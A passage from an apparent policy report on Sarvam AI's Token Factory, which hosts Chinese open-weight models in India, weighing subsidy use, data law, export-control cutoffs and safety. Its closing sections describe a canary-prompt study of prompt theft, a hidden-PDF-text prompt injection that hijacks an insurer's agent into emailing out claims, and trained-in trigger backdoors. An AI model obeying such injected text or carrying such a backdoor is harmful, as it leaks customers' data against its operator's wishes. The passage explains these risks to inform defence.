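
He also did not treat model building as the whole of sovereignty before November. In June, Business Today summarised his view as being that real AI sovereignty is about more than building models, and in July he was already talking about "token sovereignty". Critics who call the service a sudden reversal have overlooked this. A stronger criticism is that his colonial comparisons gave the public a simpler message than the company's actual plans.

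Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, defended Sarvam on the narrower ground that it had used the mission's support as the government intended. He said the support was for building Indian models, and Sarvam had used it to produce Sarvam 105B and "a few other models". He regarded the commercial service as separate from that work and thought it reasonable because "AI companies also require a revenue model".

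He also said that the government itself runs open-weight models in "harness-based services" (a harness is the software that connects a model to tools and data) to ensure that "the data does not leak out of the country". This is a strong reply to the view that open-weight models are improper in themselves, because a ministry that uses them to protect data can hardly object when Sarvam sells them to a bank for the same reason. It is less persuasive as a defence of Chinese models, because Krishnan did not say in the remarks webindia123 carried which models the government uses. They could be non-Chinese models such as Gemma and Sarvam 105B, which are also open-weight.

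Krishnan also has an interest in the answer, because a finding of misuse would have reflected badly on his ministry. Even if Sarvam used every subsidised GPU-hour for the agreed purpose, it could still disappoint people who expected it to concentrate on Indian models. In the interviews and remarks that Bloomberg and ANI reported, neither he nor the founders responded to the worry about hidden behaviour in Chinese weights.

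### The policy sceptics

Srinath Sridharan, a corporate adviser and company director, and Anand Venkatanarayanan, a researcher on security and digital policy, published their column *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* on 24 November, the day before Krishnan spoke. They call the questions about Sarvam "legitimate" and say that a company with public support must answer for the capabilities it was expected to develop. But they consider it more important to ask what kind of policy led Sarvam to make these commercial choices.

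The two columnists would measure India's success by the depth of its industry, rather than by the companies the government has selected and the GPU time it has allocated. They want to see Indian firms building foundation models, chips, applications, data banks, security products and inference infrastructure, so a platform like Token Factory belongs in the industry they have in mind. They object to committees handing out a scarce resource to a few chosen companies, with most of the computing subsidy going to model builders and very little to researchers. They would prefer a policy that let many people experiment and some of them fail.

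They also want entrepreneurs to have patient investors, the freedom to change direction when early assumptions prove wrong, and the confidence that they can criticise policy safely. It seems to follow, though they don't say so explicitly, that punishing Sarvam for adding a new line of business would make matters worse.

In their column, they report that the prompts customers send to inference providers, and the answers they get back, are already on sale in underground markets, and that India has no mature security standard for such providers. If they are right, this is a problem for the defenders, because keeping data inside the country does not by itself keep it safe, and customers have little beyond Sarvam's word on how well it protects them.

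Their explanation is hard to apply to Sarvam, the company the policy treated best. Outlook Business describes its GPU allocation as the mission's largest single subsidy. A shortage of support for small firms and researchers may well hold India back, but it does not obviously explain why the most favoured start-up started selling Chinese models. The columnists' point about patient capital fits Sarvam better. If investors want returns before a trillion-parameter model can earn any, the company has to sell something else in the meantime.

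Bordoloi makes almost the same point. He thinks the critics have "only half" of a case, and he accepts their objections about public money and data security. But Sarvam's investors want returns, he writes, and the company has to survive long enough to build models that match the world's best. He argues that reselling cheap and capable Chinese models, which is legal, is a practical way to earn revenue, and that a start-up that fails because its founders preferred "ideological purity over survival" would be of no use to anyone. His column appeared on the website of Sify, which runs data centres in India and so stands to gain if more AI computing moves there.

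Bordoloi also argues that India doesn't need to copy OpenAI or DeepSeek, because the race to build leading models is crowded, expensive and too fast for a newcomer to catch up. He would rather India repeat what it did as the internet spread, when it built a large services industry on networks and computers invented elsewhere. But he defends Token Factory on the grounds that revenue from Chinese models keeps Sarvam alive until it can build leading models itself, which is hard to reconcile with his view that newcomers can't catch up.

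Indians were arguing about this well before November. Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who led the creation of Aadhaar, championed India as the world's capital of AI uses, a position close to Bordoloi's. A week before the launch, Srinivasan (2026) argued in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* that India does not have to win the model race but must be a country that nobody can switch off and that its own citizens can trust, a view somewhere between Nilekani's and Bernstein's. Token Factory does fairly well on the first condition, since a Chinese developer can't disable weights that Sarvam has already downloaded. The critics dispute, among other things, whether citizens can trust the models.

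### Where they disagree

Evidence could in principle settle four of the disputed questions:

- Did public money help to pay for Token Factory? The founders say that none went into its chips, while Bordoloi writes as if some did.
- How much control does an Indian customer gain when Sarvam runs the model, and how much stays with the developer in China?
- Could a Chinese developer have hidden harmful behaviour in the weights, and would Sarvam be able to find it?
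- Do sales of foreign models pay for Indian ones or take customers away from them? The answer depends partly on what those customers would otherwise have bought.

People could agree on all the facts and still give different answers to the other four:

- Does sovereignty require India to build its own leading models, as Bernstein's analysts think, or is it enough to run other people's models on Indian machines?
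- What does a company owe the public after it has accepted subsidised computing? Krishnan asks for the promised models, and many of the critics expect more.
- Should a model's Chinese origin count against it even if nobody has found anything wrong with it?
- Should the government back a few champions or spread its support across many smaller firms and researchers, knowing that a good number of them will fail?

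## Whether public money pays for the service

Official records document fairly well what the state contributed to training Sarvam's own models. The founders say private money paid for the chips behind Token Factory, but there is little to check this against except some circumstantial evidence, most of which supports them.

### How the subsidy works

Private companies own the GPUs that the IndiaAI Mission subsidises. Cloud and data-centre firms bid in a government tender to rent out their chips, and 10 of the 19 bidders passed the technical review, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The lowest bid for each type of GPU set the price, and other firms could join only by matching it. The winning price was ₹139 an hour for a six-month booking of the type of Nvidia H100 that Sarvam later used. The ministry put the published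 market price at ₹400.50.

The mission then pays part of the bill for users it has approved. The government told parliament in March 2025 that the mission would pay 40 per cent (MeitY, *Democratization of AI Infrastructure*, 2025). A start-up renting an H100 at ₹139 an hour would pay about ₹83, and the mission about ₹56. The GPU owners can also sell their capacity elsewhere. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports 14 successful bidders by October.

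Sarvam got 4,096 H100s for six months at a total cost of ₹246.71 crore, of which the IndiaAI Mission contributed ₹98.68 crore. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI* takes these figures from the IndiaAI website. The total fits the tender, since 4,096 GPUs at ₹139 an hour each for 180 days come to ₹246 crore. The bill was therefore almost certainly for renting GPUs and very little else.

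The provider was Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* dates the allocation to early May 2025 and states that it was for Sarvam's large language model. If Sarvam started promptly, the six months ended in early November 2025, a year before Token Factory opened.

Sources disagree on how much of model builders' computing costs the IndiaAI Mission pays. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) says the mission funds up to 25 per cent, through a mix of grants and equity. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* repeats a Moneycontrol report that model builders get all their computing free, and that a 40 per cent subsidy applies to other work such as inference. Yet the same article gives Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore on a bill of ₹246.71 crore, which is 40 per cent.

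The figure of about ₹247 crore that critics can cite, from PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), is the total cost. PIB may have reported that total as support, in which case Sarvam would have paid ₹148 crore of its own money. Or the mission may have paid 40 per cent as a subsidy and covered the rest in some other form, such as an investment, in which case Sarvam would have paid nothing.

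### The state's stake in Sarvam

In June 2026 Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported that Sarvam had issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures in return for computing support, under the compute-for-equity arrangement Kumar had described. These debentures are loans that must eventually convert into shares, so the holder becomes a part-owner of the company instead of being repaid. The paper expected them to convert during that year's funding round and give the government 1–2 per cent of Sarvam.

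At a valuation of $1.5 billion and ₹90 to the dollar, 1 per cent of the company is worth ₹135 crore. The ₹98.68 crore subsidy would buy about 0.7 per cent at that price, and an amount equal to the whole bill would buy about 1.8 per cent. The reported range fits slightly better if the state paid more than 40 per cent of the bill. But convertible instruments often convert at a discount to the price new investors pay, and at a 27 per cent discount the subsidy alone would buy 1 per cent.

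The funding round seems to be over. In August, Sarvam closed the extension that brought in Nvidia as an investor (Kanchwala, *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*). If the June report was right, the debentures should have become shares by now, but neither Sarvam nor the government appears to have announced the conversion. The November reports from Bloomberg and ANI also don't mention a state shareholding, so it is safer to describe the stake as planned than as completed.

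A shareholder and a grant-giver want different things from Sarvam. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reports that the mission's call for proposals offered grants or computing credits, released as a company met its milestones. Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* quotes Abhishek Singh, then the mission's chief executive, as saying that companies would sell the models but the government would keep "full autonomy to use it for public good". Someone who gives a grant on those terms wants the promised model delivered on time and available for public use. Income from hosting DeepSeek is irrelevant to that goal, and may be unwelcome if it distracts the engineers.

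A shareholder gains from anything that makes Sarvam more valuable, including sales of Chinese models. If Token Factory raised the company's value by a tenth, a 1.5 per cent stake would gain about ₹20 crore.

This leaves MeitY in a slightly awkward position, because it decides whether Sarvam has misused public support while the government stands to profit from the service. The sum is tiny beside the mission's budget of ₹10,372 crore and probably had no effect on what Krishnan told reporters, but it is still a reason to want someone else to check for misuse. So small a stake also wouldn't give the state much say over which models Sarvam sells, unless the agreement includes special rights.

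### Who paid for the serving chips

Kumar also defended the service by saying that the mission's subsidy had gone to the cloud providers and not to Sarvam, according to Rediff. The scheme does work that way, but this is a weak defence, because a discount on a bill that Sarvam had to pay is worth about as much to it as cash. Paying the providers directly does make it harder for Sarvam to spend the subsidy on something other than GPU time.

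Krishnan's statement that the ministry saw no misuse is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rested partly on Sarvam's own account. There appears to be no public audit of the spending, and no public copy of Sarvam's contracts with the mission or with the owners of the GPUs that run the service.

The dates and the hardware both support the founders. The known allocation should have run out long before the launch. The mission gave Sarvam H100s, but Dhruvaraj reported in August that the company had access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, which nobody offered in the January 2025 tender. The mission has invited new bids since then, so it may have added Blackwells later. Sarvam could also afford the GPUs. Renting 2,000 at ₹400 an hour, the old list price of an H100, would cost about ₹700 crore a year, and the company raised roughly ₹2,800 crore in 2026.

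The separation is less clear than the founders suggest. If Outlook Business is right that the mission also subsidises inference, Token Factory is the kind of service that could have applied. The *Number of Our Users* page on IndiaAI's computing portal has columns for each applicant, its GPUs, the provider, the subsidy and the length of the project. A subsidised allocation for Token Factory should appear there, but Bloomberg and ANI cite no such entry.

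The ministry is also still supporting Sarvam's work on the trillion-parameter model, though webindia123's report of Krishnan's remarks doesn't give the number of GPUs. Sarvam may therefore be training on subsidised chips while running DeepSeek on others.

The two sets of chips could even be in the same building. NVIDIA says Sarvam plans to keep expanding its infrastructure with cloud partners "including Yotta", which supplied the subsidised GPUs. "Separate" might then mean separate contracts with the same provider, and only the contracts and usage records could prove that separation. Yotta had connected its systems to the mission's portal by mid-2025, according to Indian Infrastructure, so the government can presumably check which GPU-hours it paid for.

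The founders are probably telling the truth, because Yotta and the ministry should both have billing records that would make a false statement quite easy to expose. Outsiders can't yet confirm it.

### Whether the subsidy freed private money

Critics also argue that public money can in effect pay for hosting Chinese models, whichever chips they run on. If the state pays part of Sarvam's training bill, Sarvam can spend the money it saves on GPUs for those models.

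This is sometimes true. Suppose a company has ₹120 crore of its own money. Its model costs ₹100 crore to train, and the state offers to pay ₹40 crore of that. The company spends whatever is left on GPUs for serving customers. The table compares the outcome with the subsidy to three things the company might have done without it, in crores of rupees.

| Situation | Own money spent on training | Left for serving | Effect of the subsidy on serving |
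|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the subsidy | 60 | 60 | |
| Without it, the company trains the same model | 100 | 20 | +40 |
| Without it, the company trains a smaller model | 50 | 70 | −10 |
| Without it, the company trains nothing | 0 | 120 | −60 |

If the company would have trained the same model without the subsidy, the critics are right, and all ₹40 crore of public money ends up funding the serving business, even though the subsidised GPUs were used only for training. If it would have trained nothing, the subsidy draws ₹60 crore of private money into training and leaves less for serving. In general, the subsidy frees money for serving only if the company would have spent more of its own money on training without it.

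Assuming the 40 per cent figure is right, the subsidy freed money for Sarvam in 2025 only if the company would otherwise have spent more than ₹148 crore on training. Sarvam had raised only about $40 million (₹360 crore) by then and had presumably spent some of it. Without the subsidy, the same training run would have cost ₹247 crore at the tender price, more than two-thirds of everything Sarvam had raised, and about ₹709 crore at the published market price. Sarvam would most likely have trained a smaller model instead, so the subsidy probably freed little or no money, though investors might have paid for the full run if the government had not.

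The answer changes if the state covered the whole bill. Sarvam would then have spent none of its own money on those GPUs, and could have spent its training budget on other things. The confusion over whether the state paid 40 or 100 per cent therefore matters a good deal to the critics' case.

Even on the critics' assumptions, the amounts are limited. At the tender price, ₹98.68 crore would rent 2,000 H100s for about five months, and Blackwells would presumably cost more. The sum is about 3.5 per cent of what Sarvam raised from investors in 2026. Sarvam may not have spent the money on serving. If Token Factory looked profitable, investors would probably have paid for its GPUs without the subsidy, and any cash the subsidy freed in 2025 could just as well have gone on salaries.

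The argument is stronger for the support Sarvam is getting now. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, gives the usual test for a subsidy: "Would this happen anyway, without public money?" He thinks India's spending on computing mostly fails this test, because competition is making computing cheaper without the state's help. Most of the start-ups the mission supports could not obviously turn to private money instead; telecomlive's *AI mission startups face funding gap* reports that most have attracted only a fraction of what Sarvam has. Sarvam now has ample capital and has publicly promised a trillion-parameter model. If it would build that model anyway, each rupee of further support frees a rupee for something else, possibly including more GPUs for DeepSeek. The support frees less money if the model's cost would otherwise force Sarvam to shrink or delay it.

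Even if an auditor confirmed everything the founders have said, a taxpayer might still think it unfair that a company with a publicly funded head start makes money from Chinese models. Sarvam does fairly well by the standard of accountability that Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan set, since it trained its own models and published them. The mission also knew that it was supporting businesses with other investors to satisfy, because its call for proposals, according to Janmabhumi, allowed venture capitalists and industry to share the cost. It is hard to call Token Factory a breach of the terms that are public. People who think Sarvam owes more are objecting to the government's decision to ask for so little.

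## How much control hosting in India gives

A bank that uses DeepSeek through Token Factory still depends on several foreign companies, whoever paid for the chips. How much this matters depends on which parts of an AI service India needs to control. In an interview for Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*, published in March 2026, Raghavan listed the layers as energy, chips, the efficient running of imported systems at scale, models, platforms and applications. He said India has to import its chips for now, though that could change in perhaps five years, and he called the running of imported systems "another gap in India today". Token Factory is an attempt to fill that gap, so it fits his March interview better than his November speech against renting foreign AI.

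### Six layers

The table uses slightly different layers to suit a hosted model and compares three ways an Indian customer can get an answer from one.

| Layer | US or Chinese developer's own service | Chinese open-weight model on Token Factory | Sarvam 105B on Token Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The developer receives the prompts, under its own terms and its country's law | Sarvam receives them, under Indian law | Same |
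| Data centre | The developer chooses it, usually abroad | In India | In India |
| Chips | The developer's own supply | Imported Nvidia GPUs, subject to US export rules | Same |
| Serving software | The developer's | Sarvam's, running on Nvidia's | Same, tuned with Nvidia's engineers |
| Weights | The developer can change or withdraw the model | Sarvam has a copy that it can keep and adapt, within the licence | Sarvam trained and published them |
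| Successor | The developer decides | The Chinese developer decides whether to build one and publish it | Sarvam can train one if it has the money and chips |

A customer who moves from DeepSeek's own service to DeepSeek on Token Factory gains some control over four of the six layers: data, data centre, software and weights. Switching again to Sarvam 105B mainly affects the weights and the ability to train a successor, which is the layer that takes longest to acquire. Neither move affects control over the chips.

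Having the machines in India gives only limited control. A foreign developer can offer data residency, which means keeping data inside a given country, and still keep full control of the model. OpenAI, for example, has let business customers store data in India since 2025.

Sarvam also depends on Nvidia for software and engineering help, as well as chips. Nvidia says its engineers helped Sarvam build its foundation models, which Sarvam trained with Nvidia's software libraries. Much of that software is open source, so Sarvam could keep using it after a dispute with Nvidia. But CUDA, the system for programming Nvidia's GPUs, is proprietary, and moving to another maker's chips would mean redoing much of the engineering that makes the service fast.

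### Where the prompts go

Open weights make a real difference to privacy. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, resells Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are private. For Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, DigitalOcean tells customers they must accept 30 days' retention of their prompts and answers for safety reviews. It can't waive this requirement because the model isn't its own. Sarvam, by contrast, can run DeepSeek's open weights itself, so it has no technical reason to send DeepSeek anything.

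Sarvam's published documents disagree about what the company does with the text. Sarvam AI's *Every API you need*, a product page that seems to predate Token Factory, promises that the company never trains on API inputs, deletes them after processing by default and does all processing in India. Sarvam AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 29 July, is much less protective. It says that Sarvam trains on users' content unless they opt out, keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days after the last access by default, keeps usage logs for a year, and may transfer personal data to American cloud providers. The policy labels the training default "Opt-In", although it describes an opt-out.

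That policy excludes content that Sarvam processes for "business offerings, such as our enterprise accounts", which separate agreements cover. A bank can therefore negotiate the terms it needs. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a small company that signs up on Sarvam's website and pays by card, because the policy explicitly covers the developer platform. Under Sarvam AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), a data processing addendum applies where Sarvam handles personal data for a business, and product-specific terms override the general ones. The general terms took effect in July and don't mention Token Factory.

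If the privacy policy does apply to such a company, an Indian start-up that ignored its settings could be giving Sarvam training data that OpenAI would not take without its agreement. OpenAI's *Your data* says that since March 2023 it has not trained on text sent through its API unless the customer agrees, though it may keep some prompts in logs to check for abuse. Raghavan's warning that Indians "double-pay with their own data" would then apply to his own company's default. Sarvam could make clear whether the policy applies by publishing one set of terms for Token Factory.

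Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Trust Center*, a page for customers' security teams, promises India-only data residency "for Indian deployments". It also lists a firewall manager and monitoring tools from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The page doesn't connect these tools to Token Factory, but it would matter if Token Factory used them, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can require American cloud companies to hand over data they control in other countries.

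Sarvam's standard terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid for the product over the previous 12 months, or ₹1,000 if that is more, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An insurer that sends DeepSeek V4.1 Flash one claim a minute, at about ₹0.27 each, would pay roughly ₹143,000 a year. If Sarvam exposed half a million claims from the insurer's customers, the insurer could recover no more than that amount unless an exception applied. A large insurer would presumably negotiate better terms.

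### What Indian data law requires

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 puts most of the duties on the business that decides why and how to process personal data, in this case the insurer. The insurer needs consent or another lawful ground, and must keep the data secure, report breaches and delete data it no longer needs. It is also responsible for what Sarvam does as its contractor, or "data processor" in the Act's terms, and the two companies need a valid contract. Failing to take reasonable security measures can bring a penalty of up to ₹250 crore.

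The Act allows companies to transfer data abroad, except to countries that the government restricts. It leaves stricter rules to sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank, which requires payment data to stay in India. The Act also covers foreign companies that process data abroad to offer goods or services to people in India, so an Indian customer of DeepSeek's own service already has some protection on paper. The advantage of local hosting is that an Indian regulator or court can actually reach the company and its machines.

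Indian authorities can reach them too. Sarvam's terms say it will comply with government and law-enforcement requests, so a journalist or activist with reason to fear the Indian state might not feel safer on Token Factory.

Much of this protection is also not yet in force. The rules that the government notified in November 2025 gave companies until May 2027 to meet most of their duties. Sarvam claims "full" compliance with the Act on its product page but lists compliance as "in progress" in its trust centre. The second description is more believable. Until the duties take effect, a customer's contract with Sarvam matters more than the Act.

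### The risk of a cutoff

Indian officials had a recent reason to worry about losing access to foreign AI. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an American export-control directive on its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive required the company to block every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers without warning, although the directive did not order a general shutdown.

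The directive could affect people who had never bought anything from Anthropic. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that companies might have to stop their own tools from passing prompts to a controlled model, and that giving a foreign employee indirect access could count as an export. India's large outsourcing firms are unusually exposed to such a rule because they employ many thousands of engineers who work inside American clients' systems.

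Krishnan raised the matter in Washington about two weeks later, at a summit on AI supply chains. He said India wanted to use models such as Claude in public services, but "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), an ANI report, quotes him as saying that the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". He was a little more definite with the South China Morning Post, describing an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" and adding, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

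Building a payment system on this promise would be unwise. The promise comes from the Indian side's account of a conversation, depends on India remaining a trusted partner, and covers only technology the United States has already provided. Days later, government sources told ANI that Washington was setting up an approvals process and wanted some restrictions in place before new models spread widely, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). India could therefore keep the models it has but wait months for new ones.

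DigitalOcean's documentation lists Fable 5 as available again, so the June suspension was temporary. A few weeks without a model would still be serious for a hospital or tax office that relied on it.

Token Factory helps most when a foreign government orders a company to cut off access to its models. An American order can stop Anthropic from answering requests, and a Chinese order could stop DeepSeek, but neither government can delete model weights stored in an Indian data centre. If Sarvam withdrew a model, as it has done with Xiaomi's, another company could download the same weights and offer them. This protection is less useful for anyone who needs the strongest models, because those come from American companies that don't publish their weights.

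### What still comes from abroad

The United States can't easily disable GPUs that are already in India. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no kill switch. But new export rules would stop India from adding GPUs or replacing old ones. In August, Sarvam still lacked four-fifths of the Blackwell GPUs it wanted. The rules can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including India, to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027 without special permission. The Trump administration withdrew it that May.

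A chip embargo would hurt Sarvam 105B as much as the Chinese models. It would hurt Sarvam's trillion-parameter successor more, because training needs thousands of GPUs working together for months.

Licences are a smaller problem. DeepSeek and Z.ai have generally used the MIT licence, which lets anyone host, change or sell the models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, released in 2025, added a requirement that services with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name prominently. Sarvam's revenue for the whole 2026 financial year was about $5 million, so a similar clause for newer Kimi models would not affect it soon. Sarvam published its own February models under Apache 2.0, according to CIOL's *Sarvam launches open-weight AI models built for multilingual India*. That licence is irrevocable, so Sarvam cannot later withdraw the rights it gave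 users of Sarvam 105B.

Indian hosts' most serious dependence is on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. Any of these companies can keep its next model private, as Alibaba did in 2025 with Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time.

Between August and November, Sarvam replaced its GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek Flash models with newer versions. If all the Chinese developers stopped publishing new weights tomorrow, Sarvam's copies would keep working, but by next summer they would probably be a couple of versions behind what the developers were selling themselves. Sarvam could train the old weights further or switch to open models from Google and others, but neither would fully make up for losing new Chinese models, at least while these remain the best open ones.

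This is the strongest argument for also having Indian model builders. Sarvam 105B is weaker than its larger Chinese rivals for some purposes, but the people who know how to build its successor are in Bengaluru.

### The American accusation of distillation

American policy could also disrupt the supply of Chinese models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The accused companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which together made four of the six Chinese models on Token Factory.

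The accusation does not make hosting those models illegal. Distillation is a common technique and not in itself a crime, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. If DeepSeek broke those terms, the American companies would have a complaint against DeepSeek, whereas Sarvam only downloaded the resulting models. The nearest precedent is fairly reassuring for a host. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on its export blacklist, which restricted what American companies could sell to it, but American inference platforms went on offering its GLM models.

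Washington could go further, for example by allowing chip sales only to buyers who agree not to serve distilled models. There is no sign that it has asked India for this. But Sarvam would find it hard to refuse, because it runs on Nvidia chips, its shareholders include Nvidia and American venture firms, and India is trying to remain a trusted partner. A host might face commercial pressure sooner. American clients of Indian IT companies could insist that no model alleged to be distilled process their data, and some of those IT companies are the kind of customer Sarvam wants.

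Sarvam's standard terms offer little help to a customer who worries about this, because the company disclaims any warranty that its products don't infringe other people's rights. The terms also forbid customers to use outputs from Sarvam's services to train other AI systems without written permission, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do. But an open-source licence prevails if it conflicts with Sarvam's terms, so the ban may not apply to every model in the catalogue.

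The distillation accusation also matters for future models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors. If the official is right and American companies find a way to prevent distillation, Chinese open models could improve more slowly, and an Indian platform built around them would lose some of its appeal even if nobody switched anything off.

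### The government's own plan to host DeepSeek

The Indian government proposed hosting Chinese models in India before Sarvam did. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would soon host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which he presented as the answer to privacy concerns. He evidently saw no contradiction between hosting a Chinese model and building Indian ones. On the same occasion, he announced the subsidised GPU prices and invited proposals for Indian foundation models, the programme under which the mission later chose Sarvam.

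The finance ministry was more cautious. Its circular dated 29 January told staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, because of the risk to confidential documents. The circular is compatible with Vaishnaw's plan, since staff using the public DeepSeek app would have sent text to China.

Private companies acted on the idea first. Krutrim, an AI company founded by the head of the ride-hailing firm Ola, put DeepSeek models on its Indian cloud within days. In February Yotta, which would supply Sarvam's training GPUs a few months later, launched a chatbot called myShakti that ran on a DeepSeek model in its own data centre. It is unclear whether the government ever opened a DeepSeek service. Krishnan's remark this November that ministries run open-weight models internally suggests that the government kept the approach, perhaps with other models.

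This history makes it hard to argue that hosting Chinese models goes against government policy. But critics can reply that the minister was talking about a stopgap, at a time when India had no large model of its own. India now has several, built partly with public money.

### Which definitions of sovereignty Token Factory meets

Nothing in Token Factory is sovereign under the strictest definition. The article in Business Today defines sovereignty as control of the whole stack, from data and algorithms to hardware, and warns that countries without their own GPUs will remain "hostage to export restrictions". Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek both fail this test because they run on Nvidia chips. Raghavan similarly said that "Sovereign AI is only as sovereign as the hardware it runs on" in Sarvam AI's *Sarvam and C-DAC come together to build India’s sovereign AI stack*, which announces an agreement to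 run Sarvam's models on servers from a government research centre. Those servers may not pass either, since the centre designed earlier machines in the same Rudra line around Intel processors.

A standard that almost no country can meet isn't much help in choosing between services. Even the United States, which designs the leading chips, relies on Taiwan to make most of them.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) is more practical because it grades services by degree. Its top level requires complete European control with no critical foreign dependencies. A middle level, called data sovereignty, requires only that European law apply and be enforceable, and allows important foreign dependencies. If the same levels were applied to India, a Chinese model on Token Factory would reach roughly the middle level, provided Sarvam's contract keeps the data in the country. Sarvam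 105B would do slightly better, but the imported chips it runs on would keep it below the top level.

Indian officials sometimes use "sovereignty" in another sense. *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models* describes the government's language platform, which offers Sarvam's models among hundreds of others, as running on a "vendor and cloud-agnostic AI Sovereign Cloud". The phrase is praise rather than a definition, but it implies that sovereignty means being able to change suppliers. Token Factory does well by that standard, because customers can switch models easily and can take the same open weights to another host. The models also do well on Srinivasan's condition that nobody should be able to switch India off, but the supply of chips does not.

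Where a model is hosted is almost irrelevant to the cultural definition of sovereignty. In Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the researcher Ramakrishnan says that building sovereign AI is partly about making systems "reflect India's own philosophical traditions and social realities". Moving a Chinese model from Hangzhou to Bengaluru doesn't change its training. Sarvam 105B fits the definition much better, since Sarvam chose its training data with Indian languages in mind.

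The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* (2020), treats sovereignty as control, which comes in degrees and includes the ability to check and correct how something behaves. Sarvam can do this with its own model. It could also do much of this with DeepSeek's, because it has the weights and can test or retrain them. But during the beta, it told customers that it did not tune or evaluate DeepSeek V4 Flash. Unless that has changed, Sarvam controls where the model runs and who may use it, but has not checked or corrected how it behaves.

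## Whether Chinese models are safe to run on Indian machines

People who call Chinese models unsafe may mean any of four things. The developer might receive the customer's data. The model might give politically slanted answers or refuse certain subjects. Criminals might easily misuse the model or turn it against the customer who runs it. Or the developer might have trained a backdoor into it. If Sarvam runs the weights on its own machines, hosting in India resolves the concern about data, at least for a model that only answers questions. It does little about the other three, because they come from the weights.

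### What weights can and cannot send

Sarvam's engine assesses the insurer's claim by using the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picking one and repeating the process. This arithmetic cannot open a network connection. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would assess the claim just as well if Sarvam disconnected the server from the internet and entered the claim by hand.

Software that comes with the weights can pose a separate risk. Some developers publish Python code alongside their models, and files in some older formats can run code when opened. A host can avoid both problems by using a format that holds only numbers and an engine whose code it has checked.

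The host could also pass the prompts on. DigitalOcean promises never to send customers' data back to the creator of a model it hosts, but some competitors may be less careful. Between July and November 2026, the American security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a web link and fake login keys that existed nowhere else, so if anyone opened the link or tried the keys, Dragos would know someone had read that prompt. Dragos's research chief published the results on 19 November (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

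According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, a Chinese AI lab that Dragos does not name fetched the links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. It fetched links even from about two-thirds of the prompts that Dragos had marked as not for collection or storage. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and within two minutes people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai.

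Prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models triggered the same link-fetching software. The weights cannot have done this, so the hosts most likely either forwarded the prompts to the lab's own servers instead of running the model themselves, or shared their logs with the lab.

Sarvam AI describes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as "served on Sarvam infrastructure", which, if accurate, rules out forwarding of that kind. Customers can check this with Dragos's method, by putting a unique link in a few test prompts and seeing whether anyone opens it. A visit from Beijing would be strong evidence of forwarding, but the lack of one would prove less, since a lab can keep a prompt without opening its links.

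### Agents with tools

Suppose the insurer now lets the model search the claims database, open attachments and send emails, as well as write assessments. A model that uses tools like these is called an agent, and Sarvam recommends DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for such work.

The model still produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, containing, for example, the address and wording of an email. Sarvam returns the request to the insurer, and the insurer's own software carries it out.

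A dishonest claimant could submit a PDF with white text on a white background that tells the model to look up the last hundred claims and email them to a certain address. If the model mistakes this for an instruction from the insurer, it writes requests to do both, and the claims leave from the insurer's own network. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, and hosting the model on GPUs in India doesn't prevent it. The model's developer could get the same result without the PDF by training the model to write such requests whenever a certain trigger appears in its input.

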